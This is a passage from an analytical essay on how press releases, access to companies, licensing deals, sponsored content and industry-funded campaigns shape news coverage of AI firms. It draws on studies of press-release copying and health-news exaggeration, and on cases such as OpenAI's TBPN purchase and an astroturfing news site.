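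These results conflict less than they seem to, because the Cardiff team counted stories that depended on PR of any kind, including reworded PR, while Nicholls counted matching text from one distributor. If a company emailed its release straight to reporters, his method would treat the first article to copy it as original. Nicholls trusts his agency figure but warns that the PR figure may reflect the limits of the method. (A grant from Google UK supported his work.) He also cites a 2017 Dutch study by Boumans, which traced about 10% of newspaper articles mentioning certain companies and campaign groups to a release from the organisation concerned. A range of 10% to 20% seems a better estimate than 0.05% of how often a story draws on a release, at least for general news before chatbots.

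### No count for AI announcements

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for AI announcements, so any percentage given for how much AI news comes from company releases is either a guess or taken from another subject. Newsroom America's GPT-6.2 story reused OpenAI's wording, which shows that copying happens, but one story can't show how often.

The closest evidence is about tone. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed three leading American dailies and found that coverage was more positive in tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools, though it was cautious overall. Those companies may have shaped the articles, or reporters may call fewer outsiders when a product is uncontroversial. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* says that articles often support their claims with PR statements and quotations from company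 spokespeople without enough context. It is a checklist for reporters, however, and doesn't establish how common this is.

The missing study would be fairly easy to start, because launch posts are public and dated. *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?*, by Spangher, Peng and colleagues, has already assembled a much larger collection on other subjects, with 250,000 press releases and 650,000 articles covering them. It found that articles that challenged a release and put it in context used more sources. An AI version would need to discount product and benchmark names, which every article about a launch has to repeat. It would also miss anything a company told reporters only in a closed briefing.

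Chatbots may be making the overlap formula less useful. *Developing Story* (2024) studied chatbot use at two news agencies and found that reporters pasted in press releases, among other texts, to get draft articles. The published articles stayed close to the chatbot's drafts, which suggests light editing. A chatbot can reword a whole release in seconds, so a newsroom could now depend on releases more than the Cardiff newspapers did and still show little matching text.

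### When a release exaggerates

Copying a press release matters less if the release is accurate. The best evidence on whether exaggeration spreads from releases to news comes from health science, where researchers can compare both with the peer-reviewed paper they describe.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that twenty leading British universities issued in 2011, along with 668 news stories, with the papers behind them. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, applying results from animals or cells to people, and turning a correlation into a cause, such as reporting that wine "increases" the risk of cancer when the paper found only that drinking it was "associated with" cancer.

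| Exaggeration beyond the paper | Releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios look more startling than the percentages. Exaggerated causal claims were about four and a half times as common in stories after an exaggerated release (81% against 18%), which is a very large difference, but the odds ratio is roughly 20. That is because it compares odds, meaning the number of stories with the exaggeration divided by the number without it. The odds were about 4.3 to 1 after an exaggerated release (81 against 19) and 0.22 to 1 otherwise (18 against 82).

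This result is correlational, as Sumner and colleagues say. Some papers are easier to overstate than others, so a press officer and a reporter could each overstate the same paper independently. I don't expect that to explain a gap as wide as 86% versus 10%, but the data can't rule it out.

Reporters also added some exaggeration themselves. When the release had not overstated the paper, between 10% and 18% of stories still did. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to releases from scientific journals.

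Testing for a causal effect requires changing the releases and seeing whether the news changes. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) did this in a randomised trial of 312 draft releases from nine British press offices. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study being reported could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth, a control group, got only a trivial change of wording. The press offices could refuse the changes. Two researchers then coded the resulting 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release belonged to.

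Trying to correct the claims in press releases had a small effect on the news. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had tried to correct the release and 52% when they had not. The difference was statistically significant, but it came from the group that received both suggestions. With the wording suggestion alone, the figure was 49%, slightly below the control group's 52%. The main claims in the body of the stories matched the evidence in 62% of cases against 60%, which was not a significant difference.

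Adams and colleagues also compared stories by what the final releases contained, regardless of their assigned group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it didn't. This much larger gap is correlational, because press offices had decided which releases would be cautious, so the groups being compared were no longer randomly assigned.

The trial was a weak test of whether press releases influence news, because many press offices had started writing more cautiously before anyone suggested it. Among releases about observational studies, 76% of headlines were suitably cautious with the intervention and 70% without it. Even if reporters had copied every headline, a difference of six percentage points could not have changed the news much, so the small effect doesn't show that releases matter little.

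News stories explained whether a study could show cause and effect 20% of the time when the press release did, and less than 1% of the time when it didn't. This comparison is also correlational, but reporters so rarely added such a caveat when the release lacked one that the release is the most likely source.

Press officers may exaggerate to get more coverage, but neither study found good evidence that exaggeration has this effect. In the 2014 data, releases with each kind of exaggeration were about seven percentage points more likely to get news coverage than releases without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the margins of error allow for a gain of twenty points or more. In the trial, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to correct the claims in them. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements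 reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press offices later made fewer causal overstatements.

It is less certain that AI companies could tone down their announcements without any downside. Most of these releases came from universities and journals, and each had a peer-reviewed paper behind it. The closest equivalent to that paper in an AI launch is the system card, which the company also writes. Researchers could still compare the system card, the launch post and the news story in the same way to find where the caveats disappear.

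### How a third of sources became a third of articles

The press release for the British study that called the AI debate "industry-led" misstated one of the study's own findings. The study found that a third of sources came from industry, but the release changed this to a third of articles. Brennen and Nielsen had written in the factsheet's summary that "a plurality of sources originate from industry", and Nielsen later also gave the finding as a share of sources.

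The press release, which the Oxford Internet Institute also published, reported instead that a third "of articles were based on industry sources – mostly CEOs or other senior executives". A trade site for journalists then ran a story, *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, that repeated those thirteen words in a 17-word sentence. Nine of that sentence's 13 five-word sequences appear in the release, an overlap of 69% by the formula above. The story also has quotations from Brennen that aren't in the release, so someone at the site probably did some reporting and still repeated the mistake.

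The two statements mean different things. If 100 articles each have three sources, one of them from industry, a third of the sources come from industry, but every article has an industry source. If the same industry sources all appeared in 33 articles that quoted nobody else, they would still be a third of all sources, but two thirds of the articles would have no industry source. The 33% figure fits both cases, so converting it into a share of articles requires the original data. The mistake may have made industry look less prominent than it was, since nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products and initiatives.

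The wording, however, got stronger at each step. The "plurality" of sources in the summary became coverage "dominated by industry, and industry sources" in the release's headline, although two thirds of the sources came from elsewhere. The trade site then wrote in its headline that journalists were "too influenced", a judgment about cause that a count of sources cannot support. The release came from a university, and the overstatement favoured the industry's critics. The site's story included Brennen's advice to avoid "canned" quotes from press releases. A reporter could have caught the change of unit by reading the second sentence of the factsheet's summary.

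## What does control over access do to reporting?

A company can punish a reporter by withholding interviews, briefings, early models or office visits, but not press releases, which anyone can read. Critics of access journalism argue that reporters soften their stories to keep this access. Research on financial journalism gives this argument some support. For AI companies, the evidence is mostly a few well-known cases, and not all of them support it.

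### What reporters get from access

An executive interview lets a reporter ask a question the company hasn't prepared for and see a reaction that a company blog post wouldn't show. In Cadwalladr's *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (2026), an edited interview, the journalist Karen Hao recalls her first meeting at OpenAI in 2019, with Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. She asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem. Hao had thought this was an easy question, but Brockman paused for around 12 seconds, and she began asking many more.

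Reporters who visit a company's offices learn details that nobody thought to announce. Steven Levy of Wired told CJR, a magazine about journalism, that he had not expected Anthropic's assistant Claude to become a theme of his profile of the company. It became one because staff kept bringing Claude up in meetings he sat in on.

An embargoed briefing mainly gives reporters time, as it did for Axios and VentureBeat at the Astra launch. Early access to a model is the most useful kind of access for checking claims, because reporters can test the product instead of asking the company about it. Companies can also ration it easily, as the Astra launch showed.

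Nobody appears to have compared reviews of the same AI model by people with and without early access, so the claim that early access leads to praise rests on anecdotes. Fried and Franzen added caveats after their advance briefing, which is a weak counterexample.

Some briefings are also social occasions. One newsletter writer, who used to work for mainstream outlets, talked their way into an OpenAI briefing on ChatGPT for New York journalists. The writer said in Spitfire News that big technology companies like to treat reporters to "an open bar and a tray of lobster rolls" while promoting their products. Condé Nast published a programme for what was probably the same event, held at OpenAI's New York headquarters. It lists sessions on storytelling, AI agents and schools, followed by cocktails and a preview of new technology.

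The author had the impression that many reporters doubted ChatGPT but that people with more editorial power had accepted OpenAI's pitch, and that staff at traditional outlets find it hard to say what they think. This is one unsympathetic observer's view, but if it is right, editors' views matter more than hospitality such as lobster rolls.

### The price of a critical story

A small example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose access to a company is worth 1 to a reporter in each period, and the reporter values each future period at 0.9 times the one before it. A critical story appears now, and the company shuts the reporter out for the next three periods. The reporter loses

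*0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 2.44*

A reporter who cared only about this trade would publish a critical story worth 3 and drop one worth 2. The threat of losing access therefore does little to stop a major exposé. It works best against moderately unwelcome stories, such as one about a benchmark result that looks weaker on inspection.

Reporters lose less from retaliation when they have other sources. If former employees, leaked documents and outside testers can replace half of what the company provided, the loss falls to 1.22, and the story worth 2 is worth publishing. The expected loss also falls if the company might not carry out its threat. If it retaliates only one time in four, the expected loss is 0.61 even without other sources. A permanent ban that was certain to follow would raise the loss to 9 for a reporter with no other sources.

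The loss would also grow if other companies joined in. *Persona Non Grata?* (Shani and Westphal, 2016) examines how ties among chief executives help explain why corporate leaders distance themselves from journalists who write negative coverage. AI companies may be less likely to join a rival in shutting out a reporter because they compete bitterly. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, could welcome a reporter whom OpenAI refuses to see.

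In *Meet the press*, Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and found that they often face negative consequences for unflattering articles. According to figures from a 2018 draft, given in LeCompte's summary *How Financial Journalists Work*, 53% said they would very likely hear from the company's media relations officer after a negative article, but only 22% said they would very likely lose access to its managers. Only about a tenth of the journalists who received the questionnaire answered it, and according to Talking Biz News, more than 70% of those who did worked for outlets such as the Wall Street Journal, Reuters and the New York Times. Companies need those outlets, so reporters at smaller ones may face more retaliation.

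Refusing to talk can also hurt the company by reducing its coverage. *Management Disclosure and Media Coverage* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2025) used software to score how evasively managers answered questions on earnings calls. Companies whose managers dodged more questions got less coverage afterwards, especially from professional outlets that produce original content.

A company loses less by turning reporters away when it can reach the public without them. Levy thinks Mark Zuckerberg has largely stopped needing the press, because he can talk to podcasters who won't ask him hard questions. OpenAI bought a show in 2026. Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don’t Apply. We’re Not a Typical Company* (2026) quotes the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo saying at the time that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". OpenAI promised the show editorial independence, but whether or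 not it keeps that promise, a company with its own outlets can turn reporters away more easily.

### Karen Hao and OpenAI

The best-known case of an AI company cutting off a reporter is Hao's. She spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 for MIT Technology Review, when it was a little-known non-profit that advertised its openness. She told Cadwalladr that the company tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to. Her 2020 profile described a gap between OpenAI's public story and its conduct. She says OpenAI then blacklisted her. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that the company refused to speak with her for three years, and that its communications team later withdrew an invitation to interview employees at the San Francisco headquarters for her book.

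This is Hao's account, and neither Cadwalladr nor Deck includes an explanation from OpenAI. The closest thing to one is an email Sam Altman sent to staff, which Hao learned about later and paraphrased from memory on stage. By her account, Altman wrote that the profile was bad and would affect fundraising, and that staff should prove her wrong through good work and not draw more attention to the piece by fighting it in public. A company might write that whether it was punishing criticism or believed she had treated it unfairly. No company owes a reporter an interview, but other reporters could draw the same lesson from the refusal whatever the motive.

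The refusal didn't stop Hao from reporting. For *Empire of AI* (2025), she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and obtained company memos and Slack messages. In a broadcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she agreed that she had expected a total ban, but many people talked to her anyway. Mentors had told her early in her career that when a company refuses access, there will always be another way to get information.

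That advice worked for Hao, but it may not work for everyone. She had years to build sources and a whole book to use them in, while a reporter who has to file by evening can't replace a company briefing with 90 interviews. We also hear about Hao because she succeeded, whereas a reporter who lost access and moved to another beat would not be giving talks about it.

OpenAI has also become easier to report on from outside. In Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who profiled Altman for the New Yorker, says people are much more willing than before to discuss Altman's honesty. With thousands of current and former employees, several lawsuits and many angry rivals, OpenAI cannot control information as tightly as a small laboratory can.

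### Two books about the same man

Hao's book came out on the same day as *The Optimist*, by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Hagey had interviewed Altman, his family and his friends. Because the two books cover largely the same events, they allow a rough comparison of reporting with and without access.

Hagey's access does not seem to have kept damaging facts out of her book, *The Optimist*. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called it the authorised version but "no hagiography", and found disturbing traits of Altman's in both Hagey's account and Hao's. Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's book. Hagey and Hao both describe colleagues at OpenAI and at Altman's first company who did not trust him to tell them the truth.

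The two books differ more in their judgments. The Economist thought Hagey explained away some of Altman's behaviour as dislike of conflict, while Hao accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. Transformer complained that Hagey was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, particularly on the scandal over OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. But it also thought that polemics weakened Hao's reporting, and it preferred Hagey's book overall. Its review therefore doesn't support the assumption that the outsider's account must be more reliable.

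Access may have made Hagey gentler, but she might have written much the same book without it, since OpenAI had already read Hao's work when it decided whom to help. Two authors are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Levy's defence

Levy has covered technology companies for more than four decades, and he thinks access is worth having on the companies' terms as long as the reporter keeps control of the story. He tells a company where his story is going and gives it a fair hearing, but he also interviews outsiders and critics. He thinks the purpose is to record who the people at these companies are and how they work, so that critics can cite what they told him. His example is a profile of Microsoft that was mostly about its success. He also asked for interviews about its anticompetitive behaviour, and he thinks including that material made the whole piece more credible.

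He says access is much harder to get than it used to be. In 1984 he phoned Microsoft to say he was coming, and the company put him in Bill Gates's office with no press officer in the room. Now the head of a four-person startup may have a PR firm that wants to sit in on interviews. After his book on Facebook came out, the company told him that he had done a fair job and that nobody would get such access again. He finds AI companies more open, because they are "involved in something pretty scary" and want people to hear their side.

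I think Levy is right that his methods produce facts nobody else would have. Hao's own first profile depended on three days of the same kind of access. Levy's defence is less convincing on bias. He told CJR that his reputation for fairness helped him get into Anthropic, and he doesn't think AI is overhyped. Anthropic did not need to pressure a reporter with that record and those views. A company can get sympathetic coverage from reporters who sincerely believe what they write if it chooses carefully which ones to let in.

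### Favourable coverage in exchange for information

The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales described the general problem in 2003. Financial journalists rely on company managers for information, so they have an unspoken incentive to give favourable coverage in return. This can happen without anyone proposing a deal, as long as reporters feel that their future access depends on their past coverage.

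Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks*, tested this idea on newspaper stories about mergers and acquisitions from 1997 to 2016. The main comparison was between the Wall Street Journal's and the Financial Times's stories on 651 deals that both newspapers had covered. This holds the event constant, which most studies of AI coverage do not do. Xu counted a reporter as having a working tie to the buyer if the reporter had covered it at least twice in the previous year.

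Stories by reporters with such ties contained about 37% fewer negative words. The absolute change is small, because negative words made up only about 1.4% of a typical story. An average 500-word article would have seven, and a reporter with a working tie would use two or three fewer.

Xu used share prices to test whether connected reporters (those with ties through work, a shared university or social media) wrote more kindly about the deal because they knew more. The buyer's shares rose more when a connected reporter's story appeared, but the extra gain had faded after 40 trading days. If the kinder tone had reflected better information, the gain should have lasted. Connected reporters also used vaguer language and fewer numbers.

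Xu also looked at cases in which a connected reporter had left for a better job elsewhere shortly before the deal, so someone else wrote the story. The effect shrank from about 0.5% of a story's words to between 0.2% and 0.3%. This estimate is probably more trustworthy, though it comes from only 320 articles.

Xu measured repeated coverage, not access itself, so the results can't show whether a reporter was protecting a source or had come to like the managers or think as they do. Access may also improve a story in ways that a count of negative words doesn't measure. *The Hidden Face of the Media* (Li, 2015) analysed 296,497 Wall Street Journal articles and found that those by experienced, reputable reporters revealed more about companies' future earnings, partly because the reporters had first-hand access to management. A reporter with access could therefore be better informed than an outsider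 and still write slightly too favourably about the company.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to AI. AI reporters also depend on a few companies, and a claim about what a model will do in five years is as hard to check as the promised benefits of a merger on the day it is announced. But thousands of users can test an AI product within days of its release, a check that merger reporters don't have.

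### Stories that nobody writes

Self-censorship is hard to measure because a story that a reporter drops leaves no text to analyse. Counting acts of retaliation misses these stories too, because a company has no reason to punish a reporter who doesn't publish. For example, if 100 reporters each have an unwelcome story about a company, 80 might drop it to protect their access and 20 might publish. If the company then cuts off five of those 20, a researcher who counts exclusions finds only five among 100 reporters and may conclude that the company is tolerant.

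In *Avoiding Bad Press* (2011), the management scholars Westphal and Deephouse surveyed executives and journalists. They found support for the idea that chief executives cut off journalists who write negative reports, and that this can deter other journalists from writing them. Surveys have a weakness here, because few reporters want to admit that they held back, and some may not know that they did. A reporter who decides that a story is "not quite there yet" could be protecting a source or exercising good judgment, and may be unable to say which.

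An AI company could help show how access affects reporting by giving out early access at random. If fifty qualified outlets wanted ten places, it could choose ten by lottery, and researchers could compare their coverage with that of the other forty. This comparison would miss part of the effect if the outlets that lost also held back criticism in the hope of being chosen next time.

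## What does money from the AI industry and its critics buy in the media?

AI companies can reward the media with access at almost no cost, but they, their investors and their critics also spend money on it. They buy advertising, license articles and pay reporters' salaries, and OpenAI bought a talk show. Some of these payments are easy for readers to spot, while others are nearly impossible to detect. The best evidence that money changes the news comes from ordinary car advertisements, which were placed openly.

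### Advertising and sponsored articles

Sponsored content, which researchers also call native advertising, is material that an advertiser pays for and that imitates the style of the outlet or creator carrying it. Often only a short label distinguishes it from a news article, and most readers miss the label.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, tested whether readers recognize sponsored articles as advertising. A representative sample of 800 American adults read the same 515-word article about mobile banking, on a page designed to look like the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal or Vox. For most of them, the article was labeled as sponsored content from Bank of America. The researchers later asked whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where. Only 9% of those who saw the sponsored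 version identified the article as advertising.

Clearer labels helped a little. The advertisement was recognised by 3.4% of readers when the label read "partner content", 9.8% when it read "sponsored content", and 12% when it read "paid advertisement from" followed by the bank's name. When the label was in large type on a red background, 11% of readers recognised the advertisement, compared with 5.5% when it was in small grey type.

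The true figures may be somewhat higher, because some people probably took "advertising" to mean banner advertisements and so didn't mention the article. Two earlier experiments found recognition rates of 7% and 17%, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

People who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, against 4.46 among those who didn't. Only about 65 people recognised it, and they tended to be younger and better educated, so noticing the advertisement may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result gives publishers a reason to make labels hard to notice. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers toned down their labels after advertisers complained that readers could recognise the material too easily.

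Readers may respond differently to an article from an AI company than to one about banking, and those who fail to spot an advertisement don't necessarily believe it. However, some earlier experiments found disguised advertisements more persuasive than ordinary ones, because readers didn't realise they were advertisements.

A more serious worry is that advertising affects the articles nobody paid for. This is hard to test because advertisers and readers often want the same thing. If many people in a town drive Toyotas, the local newspaper will probably sell more Toyota advertisements and run more stories about Toyota, even if its reporters never think about the advertisers.

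Beattie and colleagues avoided this problem in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* by studying how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Drivers want to know if their cars might be unsafe, so readers' interests should lead newspapers to cover recalls by locally popular brands more. Advertisers' interests should lead newspapers to cover them less, because manufacturers prefer less publicity. The study found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

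This is the best available test of whether advertisers soften news about risk, because a recall is a dated public event that every newspaper could have covered, and the advertising came first. But it wasn't an experiment, and manufacturers may have preferred to advertise in newspapers that already covered the car industry leniently. The finding is also only about how much newspapers wrote about recalls, not how harshly they wrote.

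It is unclear how far the result applies to AI, because that depends on how much of their income newsrooms get from AI companies' advertising. Nobody appears to have repeated the study for AI, but researchers could do so using safety incidents that companies have disclosed, since readers have a similar interest in hearing about them and companies have a similar interest in keeping them quiet. If AI coverage followed the same pattern, the main effect would be missing stories, which readers of a single newspaper would have no way to notice.

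### Licensing deals

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its content, for example to train models or answer users' questions. Publishers usually announce these deals, but someone reading a story about OpenAI months later may not know that OpenAI pays the outlet.

Nearly twenty media groups had licensed content to OpenAI by December 2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). The prices are mostly secret, but Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in 2024. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, set up a $42.5 million pool and said it would pay publishers according to how often its products used their articles. The money goes mainly to large, established publishers. Tani (2024), in *AI companies freeze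 out partisan media*, reported that AI companies had left out right-wing sites such as Breitbart News and the Daily Caller, and most small publishers cannot afford to negotiate or sue.

The best-known accusation about these deals comes from the media critic Jeff Jarvis, who says in The Decoder's *AI companies' media deals are "pure lobbying," argues journalism professor Jeff Jarvis* that technology companies are "purchasing the silence of these publishers" on litigation and legislation. He sides with AI companies on copyright, agreeing that they may train models on news articles without permission. He doesn't claim that reporters go easier on OpenAI once their employer has a contract.

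There is some evidence that licensing deals make it harder for publishers to sue the AI companies they sign with. Semafor's *Inside the tug of war between AI and news publishers* reported that when a group of publishers planned a copyright lawsuit through their trade association, the NMA, many members' licences made it difficult for them to take direct legal action against OpenAI. But a deal with one AI company doesn't stop a publisher from suing another. The New York Times, for example, has a paid deal with Amazon and is suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

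Publishers mostly answer that they are selling something valuable at a fair price. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, told Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026 that if someone offers to pay for content and the payment seems fair, "you say yes". The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, said its agreement with OpenAI would make the magazine's stories easier for OpenAI's users to find and give it "a voice in shaping how news is surfaced". But his staff told him and the editor-in-chief in a letter, reported by Futurism, that new revelations about ChatGPT had deepened their concerns. The deal evidently didn't stop them from criticising OpenAI in public.

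Executives elsewhere were also divided. Researchers at Columbia University interviewed 34 people, most of them from news organisations, for the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025). Many interviewees saw the early deals as a useful precedent for making AI companies pay. Reactions ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money".

The news industry has had money from technology companies before. Google and Facebook each promised $1 billion for journalism in 2020 and 2021, when governments were threatening to regulate them. Within a few years, Google had cut back and Facebook had largely withdrawn. A publisher that comes to depend on licence fees could reasonably fear that AI companies will do the same. An AI company with a five-year contract probably can't stop paying over a single hostile article, so any pressure on the publisher to cover the company favourably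 should be greatest when the contract is about to expire.

Nobody appears to have tested whether licensing deals change an outlet's tone. Publishers signed at different times, so researchers could compare each outlet's coverage before and after its deal with coverage at similar outlets that had none. Suppose the share of an outlet's OpenAI stories that quoted a critic fell from 40% in the year before it signed to 32% in the year after, while the share at similar outlets without deals fell from 42% to 37%. Five points of the outlet's eight-point drop would probably reflect changes in the news itself, and the other three might be due to the deal. Those three points could also have another cause, because a publisher that is becoming more favorable to AI may be more willing both to sign a deal and to print less critical stories.

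Until someone does this study, we have only examples. Axios had its deal with OpenAI when it covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but Fried's story still reported OpenAI's admission that the model had become harder to monitor. This shows that an outlet with a licensing deal can print unwelcome facts, but not whether it prints as many as it would without the deal.

OpenAI also funds local newsrooms. In July 2026 it renewed a $5 million commitment to the American Journalism Project, a charity that supports them. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), the new two-year agreement combines direct funding with wider access to ChatGPT's business products. Newsrooms used the first round to build tools for tasks such as fundraising, translation and data analysis. None of this pays for reporting on AI, but it makes some local newsrooms depend on OpenAI for both money and software.

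### OpenAI buys a talk show

OpenAI bought TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, on 2 April 2026. TBPN is a live technology and business show that runs for three hours every weekday, in the style of a sports broadcast. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former entrepreneurs, and their guests have included Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

When OpenAI announced its purchase of TBPN, it promised that TBPN would "continue to run their programming, choose their guests, and make their own editorial decisions", and that the purchase agreement would protect this independence. The same announcement placed the show in OpenAI's strategy organisation under Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is responsible for the company's political work. OpenAI also planned to use the TBPN team's communications and marketing skills outside the show.

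Under these arrangements, the same people would cover OpenAI and help promote it, while reporting to the executive who manages its relations with governments. The roles don't directly contradict each other, since a host could choose guests freely and also advise OpenAI on marketing, but newspapers traditionally separate such jobs so that a reporter doesn't have to keep them apart mentally. Hays described the move as one "from commentary to real impact" in how people understand the technology, which is closer to a company spokesperson's job than a journalist's.

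TBPN had expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026, but its advertising business was to wind down under OpenAI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. That would leave the hosts dependent on OpenAI alone for income. Coogan also said on air that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had invested in his first company and that they had known each other for about 13 years.

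Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us". Coogan argued that they could say whatever they wanted because the show was live and nobody at OpenAI had to approve anything first. This is a fair point about censorship before broadcast, but a host might still choose not to spend twenty minutes on an embarrassing story about the company that employs him.

Lehane defended the arrangement by telling Semafor that the more independent the show was, and the more people recognised this, "the more effective it's going to be". OpenAI therefore has a selfish reason to keep its promise, since an obvious mouthpiece would lose viewers and guests. But that reason is weakest for stories that could seriously harm OpenAI, where independence matters most.

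Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) put the reported price of TBPN in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The Nation (2026) put the audience at about 70,000 viewers per show. If the price was $200 million, OpenAI paid about $2,900 per viewer, or roughly 40 times the show's expected advertising revenue for 2025. OpenAI was more likely attracted by the audience, which is concentrated in the technology industry, than by the advertising income. Lehane also said that OpenAI would provide the resources to reach many more people.

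TBPN was still a daily live show in November 2026, according to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026). Researchers could compare recordings from before and after the purchase to see if the hosts criticised OpenAI as often and if executives from rival companies still came on. No such comparison seems to exist yet, so the evidence shows a conflict of interest but not its effect on the programme.

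### Paid influencers and fake reporters

Build American AI, a group that campaigns for the industry's favoured policies, has used messengers whose backing was much harder to see than TBPN's ownership. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Super PACs must disclose their donors, but Build American AI is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to. When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising.

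In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers fees such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message about the threat from Chinese AI. Lorenz knew this because the campaign had offered her money too. A staffer at the agency running the campaign said it aimed to shift public debate subtly, according to the passage quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. This is good evidence of what the group wanted to buy, but it doesn't show how many people saw the videos or whether any of them changed their minds.

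Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group also spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, then described more than 500,000 sign-ups as "grassroots" advocates. The group spent about a dollar per sign-up. Most appear to have been real people, but a reporter who cites the total as evidence of public enthusiasm would be repeating the result of an advertising campaign.

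Some of the messengers were fake. In June 2026, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts exposed by Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The two had linked Build American AI to one account that mocked people who fear AI and to another, "John Doomer", that posed as such a person and used violent language. A fake extremist could mislead journalists as well as the public, since reporters often look to social media for examples of what a movement's members think.

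One strange case is The Wire by Acutus, a website that called its articles "independent journalism". In spring 2026, an Acutus reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only a written interview. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) found no sign that Chen existed.

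Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written. The site's publicly visible code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" could ask. According to editing records also exposed in the code, somebody typically took 44 seconds to deal with all the problems the site's software had flagged in an article, and published it ten seconds later. The software marked 42 of the articles as still needing revision.

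About 15% of the articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. They criticised Anthropic and objected to state regulation, as Leading the Future also did. Many of the others favoured drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry or Republican Senate candidates. Johnston thought this mixture resembled a public relations firm's client list, and traced a series of links from the site towards OpenAI. The evidence gets weaker along the way:

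| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | Detector results, site code and editing records | Strongly |
| "Michael Chen" was software | No trace of such a reporter; the site's code refers to a "reporter agent" | Well, though indirectly |
| The PR firm Novus Public Affairs ran the site | Its president promoted articles and appeared in one; topics matched its clients' interests | A plausible inference |
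| Leading the Future had a connection to the site | It said a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge, and dropped the vendor | Admitted, but only through the vendor |
| OpenAI paid for or directed the site | OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future | Not shown; OpenAI denies supporting the group |

Futurism, which also covered the story, said the link to OpenAI was "not a smoking gun", which seems right. Johnston also had a personal stake. He says an anonymous account run by the same political network had targeted him.

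OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company added that it had never donated to a super PAC and didn't direct Leading the Future's activities. It also criticised astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement.

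Some facts complicate these denials without disproving them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million, which OpenAI describes as a personal donation. Lehane advised the people setting up the super PAC, though he says he is no longer involved. Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, contradicted the denials most directly. In May he texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", as Transformer revealed in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future and OpenAI said this was untrue.

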